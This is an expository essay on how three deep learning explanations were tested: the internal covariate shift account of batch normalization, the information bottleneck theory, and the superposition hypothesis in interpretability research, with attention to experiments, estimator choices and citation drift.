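Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the internal covariate shift explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* By then more than 6,000 papers had cited the method. The MIT team cited Rahimi and Recht's talk on how little anyone understood batch normalization's success, and thanked both men for comments on a draft.

Santurkar and colleagues trained a standard VGG image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, for 15,000 steps. With batch normalization, the network trained much faster and reached 83% accuracy on new images, compared with 80% without it. But when they plotted the inputs to the network's layers over time, as Ioffe and Szegedy had done for one neuron, the inputs looked about equally steady in both versions.

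The researchers then reintroduced the shift by adding random noise to every activation, for every example, after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step. The settings that controlled its size were 0.5 for the mean and 1.25 for the spread, which is substantial compared with activations just scaled to a standard deviation of one. If batch normalization helps because it steadies the layers' inputs, this noise should have removed most of the benefit.

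| Network | Inputs to its layers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | fairly steady | slow |
| With batch normalization | about as steady | fast |
| With batch normalization, then noise | least steady of these three | almost as fast |
| Ordinary, with the same noise | unsteady | fails completely |

The network in the third row had less steady inputs than the ordinary one and still trained much better, which counts against the 2015 explanation. The last row shows that unsteady inputs can do harm, but a network with batch normalization apparently tolerates them.

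Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of the shift, closer to the worry that each layer keeps having to readjust. For a given layer, they computed the gradient *G* at the current weights. They then updated only the earlier layers and computed the same layer's gradient again, calling it *G*′. The shift is the distance between the two:

shift = ‖*G* − *G*′‖

The shift is zero if updating the earlier layers does not change the layer's gradient. They also compared the directions of *G* and *G*′, which removes the effect of their size. On VGG, the networks with batch normalization had at least as much shift as those without it. The gap was much wider in a 25-layer linear network trained on 1,000 random examples. This network had almost no shift throughout training without batch normalization. Adding batch normalization made *G* and *G*′ nearly uncorrelated, yet the network reached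 a much lower loss.

### The rival explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient describes the slope only at the current weights. If the slope changes abruptly nearby, a long step may increase the loss, so the learning rate has to stay low. When the loss is smoother, the slope changes gradually and longer steps are safe. To test this, the team paused at points during training, moved various distances along the gradient, and recorded the loss and the new gradient at each distance. Without batch normalization, the loss varied widely, especially early in training, and the gradient changed nearly a hundred times as much as it did with batch normalization.

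They also proved a bound for a single layer. Let ∇*L* be the gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's outputs over a batch of *m* examples, ∇*L̂* the same gradient after adding batch normalization, and *ŷ* the normalized outputs. Then

‖∇*L̂*‖² ≤ (*γ*²/*σ*²) · (‖∇*L*‖² − ⟨1, ∇*L*⟩²/*m* − ⟨∇*L*, *ŷ*⟩²/*m*)

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would only raise all the outputs together or stretch them all apart, and normalization cancels both changes. Neither term can be negative, so the gradient cannot grow as long as *γ* is no larger than *σ*. If *γ* is larger, the factor in front could outweigh the subtraction, though the team found that *σ* tends to be large in practice.

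As a further check, they tested three other ways of normalizing, which scaled activations by different measures of size and did not control the variance. All three sped up training and smoothed the loss about as much as batch normalization did, although they made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network without normalization.

Santurkar and colleagues make a stronger case against internal covariate shift than for smoothness. Their noise experiment changed the supposed cause directly, and the benefit remained. They did nothing equivalent for smoothness, such as roughening the loss of a normalized network to see whether training slowed. They showed that smoothness and fast training occur together in several methods, which fits their account but would also fit a third factor causing both. They also left out residual networks, a very common design, because these bring some of the same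 benefits and would have confused the comparison.

### Can another definition save the idea?

Because the 2015 paper was vague, its supporters have room to dispute the noise experiment. Ioffe and Szegedy defined the shift as a change that comes from the network's own parameters, so on a strict reading, adding random noise did not add any internal covariate shift. Noise that changes at every step also has no lasting direction, which lets the later layers settle on weights that work on average. Training may instead push a layer's inputs steadily in one direction, and the later weights then have to keep adjusting.

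*An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) supplies some of the missing mathematics. It treats the layers after a given point as a separate network whose inputs depend on every earlier weight. Normalizing puts an upper limit on the shift, but the limit is less reliable when a batch gives a poor estimate of the true mean and variance.

This goes some way towards giving Lipton and Steinhardt the definition they wanted, but it does not answer the noise experiment. The 2015 argument was that later layers are harder to train when their inputs change, and those layers compute the same thing whether noise or a parameter update caused the change. A defender would have to claim that only slow, persistent drift does harm. Researchers could test this new claim by adding an offset that grows gradually over training, instead of one that changes at random. The gradient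 measure did isolate the effect of parameter updates, and batch normalization did not reduce the shift on that measure. A defender can reject that measure too, but then needs another on which batch normalization reduces the shift and the reduction speeds up training. An upper limit on the shift helps to show the reduction, but not its effect on training speed.

### What researchers think now

*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on the exact mechanism behind batch normalization, and *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond* (2024) questions whether smoothness is enough to account for the effect. The MIT team had also argued, as a smaller result, that batch normalization gives training a better starting point, but *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) refutes this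 with a counterexample. The team's noise experiment and smoothness measurements did not depend on that result.

More recently, *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) returned to the inputs of each layer and proposed that the highest safe learning rate depends on how strongly those inputs line up along a single direction, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from them. In an image network without batch normalization, this eigenvalue grew to around 1,000 in the later layers, but it stayed small with batch normalization. If this is right, Ioffe and Szegedy were right to focus on layer inputs, but the shape of the inputs at any one moment matters rather than how much they change between steps.

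The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) introduces normalization as a way to make the curvature of the loss about equal in every direction, which helps gradient-based methods, and cites 1998 work by LeCun and colleagues. Ioffe and Szegedy had also cited that work, for the finding that networks train faster on normalized inputs.

In July 2025 Ioffe and Szegedy's paper won a Test of Time award at ICML, where it was first published. Ioffe called his talk *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected* (2025). According to a viewer's notes, *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), he spent part of it on later research for and against the proposed explanations for why the method works. The conference's award page nevertheless carried the original abstract unchanged, including its claim that changing inputs slow down training.

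### What students still read

Some teaching material now questions the original explanation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation", but adds that this motivation deserves no more criticism than thousands of equally vague claims made in the field every year. *Batch normalization*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, describes the 2015 account as contested and summarises the MIT team's findings.

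Many newer texts still give the 2015 explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that batch normalization serves to "resolve the problem of internal covariate shift". *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target", and *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, gives the same account as fact. A long review, also titled *Machine Learning* (2025), is a little more careful, saying only that the shift "may" cause trouble. These are only examples, so they cannot show which explanation most students meet, but they do show that a student could learn the 2015 one from a text published eight years after the experiment that contradicted it.

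Papers can cite the experiment and still imply that the first explanation holds. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents both explanations and calls them complementary, although the noisy networks kept the benefit without the stability that was supposed to produce it. *Bug or Feature²* (2026), a research paper on how weights drift during training, credits Santurkar and colleagues with establishing "additional benefits beyond distributional stability". A reader who knew their work only from that sentence would think they had confirmed the first explanation and added to it.

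## What happened when the information bottleneck theory of deep learning was tested?

According to the information bottleneck theory, a deep network first fits its training data, then discards most of the information its layers hold about the inputs, which lets it handle new examples well. Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv published experiments supporting the theory in March 2017. A recorded talk and an enthusiastic magazine article made it famous that summer and autumn. By November, another team had posted experiments that contradicted its main claims. The usual explanation of batch normalization, by comparison, had gone three years without a direct test.

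### Measuring the information in a layer

The theory depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an input *X* is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns. Finding out which one takes 12 yes-or-no questions, because 2¹² = 4,096, so the uncertainty *H*(*X*) is 12 bits. If a layer's activations *T* narrow the choice to 2,048 patterns, 11 questions remain, and *T* carries 1 bit of information about *X*. In symbols,

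*I*(*X*;*T*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*T*)

where *H*(*X*|*T*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *T*. The same formula gives *I*(*T*;*Y*), the information that the layer carries about the correct label *Y*.

In 1999 Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek used mutual information to define a good summary of data. The summary should carry as little information as possible about the input while still predicting the label, so the best *T* is the one that minimizes

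*I*(*X*;*T*) − *β* · *I*(*T*;*Y*)

The number *β* sets the balance between keeping information about the label and making the summary shorter, with a larger *β* favoring information about the label. If the task is to recognize dogs, a good summary of a photograph leaves out the house in the background. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied this idea to deep networks and suggested that each layer comes close to an optimal summary of this kind.

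### The claims of 2017

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained very small networks on a made-up task with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and two labels. They trained 50 networks from different random weights and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, a period the researchers called fitting. They then lost information about the input over the following thousands of passes, a period the researchers called compression.

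Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the random choice of examples for each training batch. Early in training, the batches mostly moved the weights in similar directions. After about 350 passes through the training data, the remaining error was small and the differences between the batches' updates outweighed the average update, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random movement removes details of the input that the label does not depend on. They believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

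Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby hedged some of their claims. They wrote that the compression phase "should be verified on larger problems", and made their closing claim about the success of deep learning conditional on the findings holding for other networks and tasks. But they wrote that they were convinced their observations were general, and their abstract describes compression as a feature of "standard" deep learning. For a more realistic task, recognizing the handwritten digits in MNIST, they checked only that the gradients became noisy. They took this to be enough for compression to occur and did not measure the information itself.

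### A talk in Berlin

The theory reached most people through a YouTube video of a talk Tishby gave in Berlin. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) reported in September that AI researchers were sharing the video widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had emailed Tishby that the talk contained a really original idea that might answer a major puzzle, though he would "have to listen to it another 10,000 times to really understand it". Alex Alemi of Google thought the idea "could be very important". The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that, as a general principle of learning, it "somehow smells right".

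All three men were careful to endorse the idea only as promising. The article's headline was stronger. Wired reprinted the story, and insideHPC's *New Theory Unveils the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) repeated parts of it almost word for word. Weng (2017) watched the talk and wrote a blog post explaining the two phases. The coverage included one piece of new evidence, Tishby's statement to Quanta Magazine that he and Shwartz-Ziv had since seen the same two phases in a network with 330,000 connections trained on MNIST. He said he was "completely convinced" that the phases were general. That experiment was not in the paper, so readers could not check how he had measured the information.

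Quanta Magazine also quoted a sceptic, Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, who pointed out that some very large networks generalize well even though researchers stop training them too early for a long compression phase. Tishby replied that the networks Saxe had analyzed differed from standard ones.

### Changing one part at a time

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested the theory experimentally in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They started from code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had given them and reproduced the two phases. They then changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 for very negative sums and at 1 for very positive ones. Most networks in practice use ReLU, which outputs the larger of 0 and the sum, so it has no upper limit.

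With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the networks still generalized well. The team also tried softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, and saw modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, showed none. On MNIST, tanh networks compressed and ReLU networks did not, although the researchers trained each only once because of the computation required.

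The next experiment used deep linear networks, in which each neuron simply passes on its weighted sum. These are too simple for most real tasks, but the team could calculate their error on new data exactly, and also their mutual information, once they had assumed a fixed amount of noise in each layer. None of the linear networks compressed, whether they generalized well or overfitted. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data did compress, and overfitted anyway. Between them, the experiments produced all four combinations:

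| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed** | tanh network on the original task | tanh network with 30% of the data |
| **Did not compress** | ReLU network, one linear network | another linear network |

Saxe and colleagues tested whether randomness in training causes compression by computing each gradient from the whole training set, which removes the differences between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The gradients of ReLU networks also went through the change that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had treated as sufficient for compression, but no compression followed. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Randomness in training can make the final weights differ from one run to another, but this does not imply that any one trained network loses information about its inputs.

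"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" reported something like the forgetting that Tishby had described. In its experiment, a linear network received 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, as expected of a network learning to ignore them. But the decline happened while the network was still fitting the useful inputs, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input did not fall.

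### The reply on OpenReview

The team had submitted its paper to ICLR, a machine learning conference that posts submissions on OpenReview, a public site where anyone can comment. The blog post *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), named after the submission, summarised it on 24 November, while the authors were still anonymous. The blogger had covered the original paper enthusiastically the week before, and now called the critique "an important update".

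Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the critique on OpenReview, arguing that Saxe's team had failed to see compression in ReLU networks because its estimates of mutual information were poor. ICLR accepted the Saxe paper, but the objection was serious because both sides had only estimated *I*(*X*;*T*), not measured it directly, and the estimates depended on a choice unrelated to how the networks worked.

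### Why the bins mattered

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. As long as the 4,096 patterns all produce different activations in a layer, the pattern can be determined from the exact activations, so *H*(*X*|*T*) is zero and *I*(*X*;*T*) stays at 12 bits, the same as before training. The problem is worse for continuous inputs, because the mutual information is generally infinite.

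Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got a changing number by dividing each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recording only which bin each activation fell into. For a single neuron, the estimate then depends entirely on how the patterns are spread over the bins:

| Where the 4,096 activations fall | Estimated *I*(*X*;*T*) |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 16 bins | 4 bits |
| Evenly over two bins | 1 bit |
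| All in one bin | 0 bits |

The true value could be 12 bits in every row.

Training tends to move a tanh neuron down this table. Each bin is about 0.067 wide, so the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains the activation for any weighted sum above about 1.7. For a neuron with one input and a weight of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give activations of 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. If training raises the weight to 5, the activations become 0.987 and 0.9999, which both fall in the top bin. The next layer still receives two different numbers, so no information has been lost. Once the weights are large enough, nearly every input gives an activation in one of the two end bins, and if half fall in each, the estimate is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. With ReLU, about half of the inputs give zero and the rest spread over more bins as the weights grow, so the estimate rises.

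Saxe and colleagues showed how much the measured compression depended on the bins by changing the bins while keeping the same tanh network. They first made the bins as fine as the computer's number format allowed. The information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, and it fell only in the smallest layers near the very end of training, when rounding made some activations identical. In another analysis, they spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum instead of the output, which put many more bins near outputs of −1 and 1. Most layers showed no compression on that measure either.

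Binning also made estimates of mutual information depend on the scale of a layer's activations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had thought mutual information suitable for comparing different networks because rescaling does not change its true value. In a linear network with two weights, halving the first and doubling the second leaves every output the same, so the two versions must generalize identically. But if the estimate assumes a fixed amount of noise in the middle layer, the estimated information about the input is lower for the rescaled version.

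### What each side got right

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were right that a different estimator could reveal compression where Saxe's team had found none. A reader commenting on the November blog post pointed to a new estimator, EDGE, which reportedly showed compression with ReLU. Geiger (2020) reviewed later research in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and described other cases. One group adjusted the bins to each layer at each stage of training and saw compression in some ReLU networks, depending on their starting weights. ReLU networks also compressed when the training method penalized large weights.

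This defence weakens the original evidence as much as it weakens the critique, since the 2017 results came from one fixed set of bins. Geiger concludes that researchers using different estimators are measuring different things, even when their charts have the same axis labels. Finding compression with EDGE therefore does not contradict finding none with equal bins. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues changed the abstract to put more of the blame on the assumptions needed to get a finite number.

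The estimation problem is a much weaker defense of the claim that compression comes from randomness in training. Saxe's team used the same bins for networks trained with and without random batches, and tanh networks compressed either way, so whatever the estimate was measuring did not require random batches.

The evidence also favored Saxe's team on generalization. Geiger describes accurate networks in which nearly every example has its own bin throughout training, so compression on this measure cannot be necessary for good performance. He judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one. Some studies found that compression in the final layer accompanied better generalization. That layer's outputs represent the network's confidence in each label. As confidence grows, they cluster around a few patterns, so some compression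 there is unsurprising.

Geiger tabulated 20 studies, of which five found no compression and nine had inconsistent results. Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the five with Alemi, who had welcomed the theory in Quanta Magazine. Geiger also lists that study as evidence against a causal link, although it examined idealized, infinitely wide networks.

### Noise, clusters and new definitions

Putting real noise into the network is one way to get a finite quantity without arbitrary bins. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) did this in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* and developed a way to estimate the information accurately. Compression occurred in their noisy networks when the activations for examples with the same label gathered into tight clusters, because noise then makes neighbouring examples hard to tell apart. They showed that the binned estimates in earlier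 papers had been measuring this clustering as well.

The 2017 charts can therefore be read as showing that the tanh networks' activations clustered late in training, which does not necessarily mean the networks lost information. Clustering could still matter for generalization, but that would need a separate test, because Goldfeld and colleagues reported new evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

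Other researchers used networks whose neurons can take only a few values, which makes the mutual information finite without added assumptions. In one study that Geiger reviewed, the neurons switched on or off at random with known probabilities, and the researchers could calculate the information exactly on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. Information about both the input and the label rose throughout training. In another study, whose neurons could only take the values −1 or 1, fitting and compression happened at the same time.

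*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) changes the definition instead, and reports clear compression phases in many settings where the standard version fails, including with ReLU. The new measure may prove more useful, but these results do not support the 2017 claim, which was about *I*(*X*;*T*). The link to generalization also has to be shown again for the new measure.

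### The theory's standing

Tishby continued to present the theory in strong terms. In *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of an invited talk at a physics meeting in March 2018, he described deep networks as "provably optimal universal learning machines". In slides for a tutorial that September, Tishby (2018) still listed the layers' convergence to the theoretical optimum as a main result. By 2020, according to Geiger, the 2017 paper had more than 550 citations and had not passed peer review. Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, listed it among three manuscripts still to be published.

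Researchers now usually mention the objections when they describe the theory. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teaches the two phases with a caveat about the debate. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) reports inconsistent findings on whether compression occurs at all, but credits the theory with inspiring new research. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites both the ReLU result and a later study that found compression with ReLU on tasks where part of the input was irrelevant. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) is the harshest of the four, calling many earlier analyses unreliable even on whether there is a compression phase. It experiments on networks with two-valued neurons and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalization.

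*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the theory to the training of large language models. It notes the criticisms but describes the two phases as a prediction of the 2015 paper that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then "confirm". In 2017, they presented the phases as a new discovery and called compression "surprising". A confirmed prediction would be stronger evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the results, so the retelling makes the theory look better supported than it was.

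### Why the test came so quickly

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's theory was much easier to test than Ioffe and Szegedy's. They specified which quantity should fall, when in training it should fall, and why, and each of these claims could fail separately. They also shared their code, and their networks were small enough for another group to retrain many times with one part changed. Switching from tanh to ReLU took little compute and could distinguish their theory from the rival explanation. If compression came from tanh outputs crowding into the end bins, as the rival explanation held, the switch should remove it. Their theory attributed compression to the randomness of training, so it predicted that the switch would make no difference.

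Publicity probably also helped settle parts of the dispute quickly. Quanta Magazine had reported Saxe's doubts by September, and within months both the critique and the reply were public on OpenReview. Other parts still took years because mutual information has an exact formula, but the charted values were estimates made by sorting neuron activations into 30 bins. The team that switched to ReLU could refute the claim that deep networks in general show compression on that measure. Testing whether a network actually loses information required other networks, in which mutual information was finite.

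## How did superposition grow from a speculative claim into a working assumption?

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) then showed that training can produce it in very small networks. Researchers now base methods for large language models on it, though they have much less direct evidence that it occurs in those models. Superposition is harder to test than the information bottleneck theory was, because testing it in a large model would require a list of the model's features, which nobody has.

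### Three claims and two examples

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to Schwann's partly mistaken claims about cells. They admitted that their evidence for similarity across networks was anecdotal. Superposition came up in their discussion of two examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and was not one of the three claims.

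One neuron, labelled 4e:55, fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues stated without qualification that "this neuron isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces." Their evidence came from feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites a neuron as much as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This counts against a simple shared shape, such as a rounded one with two bright spots. But it depends on people's judgment of what the images show, and a shared property that nobody has a word for could have produced the same images.

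Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The other example was a circuit. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car neuron feeds into several neurons there that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues wrote that this "suggests" polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", since the network had already separated cars out before mixing them with dogs. They called the pattern superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, hedging this with "presumably" and "we believe". They were less cautious in writing that the network can "accurately retrieve" the dog feature later as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, though they reported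 no measurement of that accuracy.

The team therefore worded its claim about the neuron more firmly than its claim about the circuit, although its evidence for the neuron was a set of pictures and it could read the circuit's weights. The name "superposition" also covered both the wiring and a proposed reason for it. Anyone can check that the weights from the car neuron lead to dog neurons, but the weights don't show whether the network is wired this way to fit in more features. Both examples were disputed again in 2026.

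The idea of superposition is older than *Toy Models of Superposition*, which originally traced it to polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues later revised the web version to credit Arora and colleagues, who had studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Arora's group suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is the sum of several vectors, one for each meaning. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also credits Gabriel Goh's 2016 work.

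### Five features in two dimensions

The activations of a layer with two neurons can be drawn as a point in a plane, and each feature as an arrow. The dot product of the point and an arrow, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If two arrows are perpendicular, their dot product is zero, so neither feature affects the reading of the other, but a plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular arrows.

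Suppose a network has to store five features in this plane. It can use five arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four should be zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then replacing negative results with zero makes them zero, and a neuron can do both steps with its constant *b* and ReLU.

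| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

*Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the idea to mathematicians with the same pentagon and the reading of 1.31. In the first row, the correct feature survives but comes out too weak, at 0.69. A network can correct this by making all the arrows about 1.2 times longer and subtracting a little more, but a feature at half strength would then read as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

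In the last row, features 1 and 3 are present, but the network misses both and finds feature 2 instead. Such errors matter more when features often occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about one in ten inputs with at least one feature has two or more. If each is present half the time, more than eight in ten do. Storing extra features is therefore worthwhile only when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

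Larger layers can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reading the features back is harder than storing them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of *k* present features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to *k*², while slower methods that search for the sparsest solution need roughly in proportion to *k*. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that even with purely linear reading, an exponential number of features can fit if few are present at once. These results describe how many features a layer can hold, and experiments are needed to test whether training uses that capacity.

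### What the toy models did

Elhage and colleagues made up their own features. Each training example was a list of *n* numbers. Each number was zero with probability *S*, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list *x* into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the dot product with each direction to reconstruct the features. The loss was the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with some features weighted more heavily than others.

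For comparison, the team trained a version without ReLU. It always kept the *m* most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The version with ReLU did the same when features were usually present. With five features and two dimensions, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

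In the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, the team could calculate the best solution. A network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both on the same line, one as positive and one as negative. The best choice switched abruptly as the features became sparser or their relative importance changed, and the trained networks did the same. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the case exactly, without the constant *b*, and found a solution the team had missed, in which the network gives both features similar weights and so confuses them. This happens when both features are common and important.

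In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, groups of features tended to form regular shapes, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The team thought this might be partly a quirk of the setup, because it seemed "too elegant to be true".

These networks only stored features, and their middle layer had no neurons in the usual sense, because rotating all the directions together would have changed nothing. In another experiment, the team added ReLU to the middle layer and trained the network to compute the absolute value of each input. Doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The team gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron served one feature. As the features became sparser, more and more neurons served several, until all of them were highly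 polysemantic. Here the researchers knew why the neurons were polysemantic, because they had defined the features themselves.

Other groups checked these results more thoroughly than usual. The paper's web page includes replications by people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. Redwood found that the point at which a network switches depends heavily on its activation function.

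### What a toy model can show about a large one

The toy models were a fair test of whether superposition is possible, because the result could have gone against the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed" if networks could not store more features than they have dimensions, and their toy model without ReLU did not do so. They also listed "Superposition is a real, observed phenomenon" among their results. The sentence before it limits the whole list to their toy models, but readers can easily miss this limit when someone quotes only the one line.

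The experiments could not show how common superposition is in other networks, because the researchers supplied the conditions that favor it. They made the features sparse and, in most experiments, independent of each other, and they rewarded the network for recovering each one. Language models are instead trained to predict text, and nobody knows how many features they would benefit from storing or how sparse those features are. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

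"Toy Models of Superposition" lists four observations that fit its model. Polysemantic neurons exist, and they often share a layer with interpretable ones. InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, which detect features such as floppy ears that are rarer than the edges detected in early layers. Neurons in the first layer of language models tend to be very polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English and in German. These observations are weak evidence because the researchers already knew about them and the hypothesis had been invented to explain the first. The researchers did not ask whether a rival explanation would fit all four equally well.

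They also made a riskier prediction, that mixture-of-experts models should show less superposition. These models run only some blocks of neurons on each input, so adding neurons takes little extra computation and there is less need for features to share them. Four years later, Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and found none. The first open question that Elhage and colleagues had listed was "Is there a statistical test for catching superposition?"

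### From hypothesis to premise

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called superposition "a hypothesized phenomenon" and "one potential cause" of polysemantic neurons, but they also built a method on it. They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer with 512 neurons and, because they believed the layer "likely" used superposition, made the dictionaries larger than the layer. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 items. They described their goal as extracting features "from superposition". On Latour and Woolgar's scale, superposition is a type 2 claim in the paper's introduction but close to type 5 in its method.

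The hedging weakened unevenly. Five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) stated that polysemanticity "is a consequence of" superposition, in a list of definitions where readers would not expect a hypothesis. The 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in 2024, is more careful. It says the toy networks showed that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations", and that this result prompted the effort to decode superposition with learned dictionaries.

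Other papers treat the premise as settled by logic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that when there are more features than neurons, neurons "are forced to be polysemantic". This is correct, but it does not establish whether a given network represents more features than it has neurons.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) goes further and counts sparse autoencoder results as "direct empirical evidence for superposition", reasoning that so many directions in so few dimensions must overlap. The argument is circular because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training, and any 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space have to overlap, whatever the network is doing. Shi and colleagues report that Google's team made a similar point when it released its Gemma Scope autoencoders, warning that a dictionary with 30 million items would not establish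 that a model has 30 million features.

The premise has also shaped the choice of methods. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss "weight superposition", in which overlapping features produce weights that aren't useful in the computation. They call such weights "a central issue" for understanding a model as a whole. They developed attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at a particular output, mainly to avoid these weights.

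Some reviews still treat superposition as unproven. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 review that compared three explanations of polysemantic neurons and adopted superposition as a working hypothesis. This is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, as long as researchers state which results depend on the hypothesis.

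### The evidence from language models

Gurnee and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find superposition in real language models. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that each read only a few neurons. They expected early layers to combine word fragments into meaningful units such as phrases. Phrases seemed well suited to superposition because there are far more common phrases than neurons, and only one phrase can end at a given point in a text.

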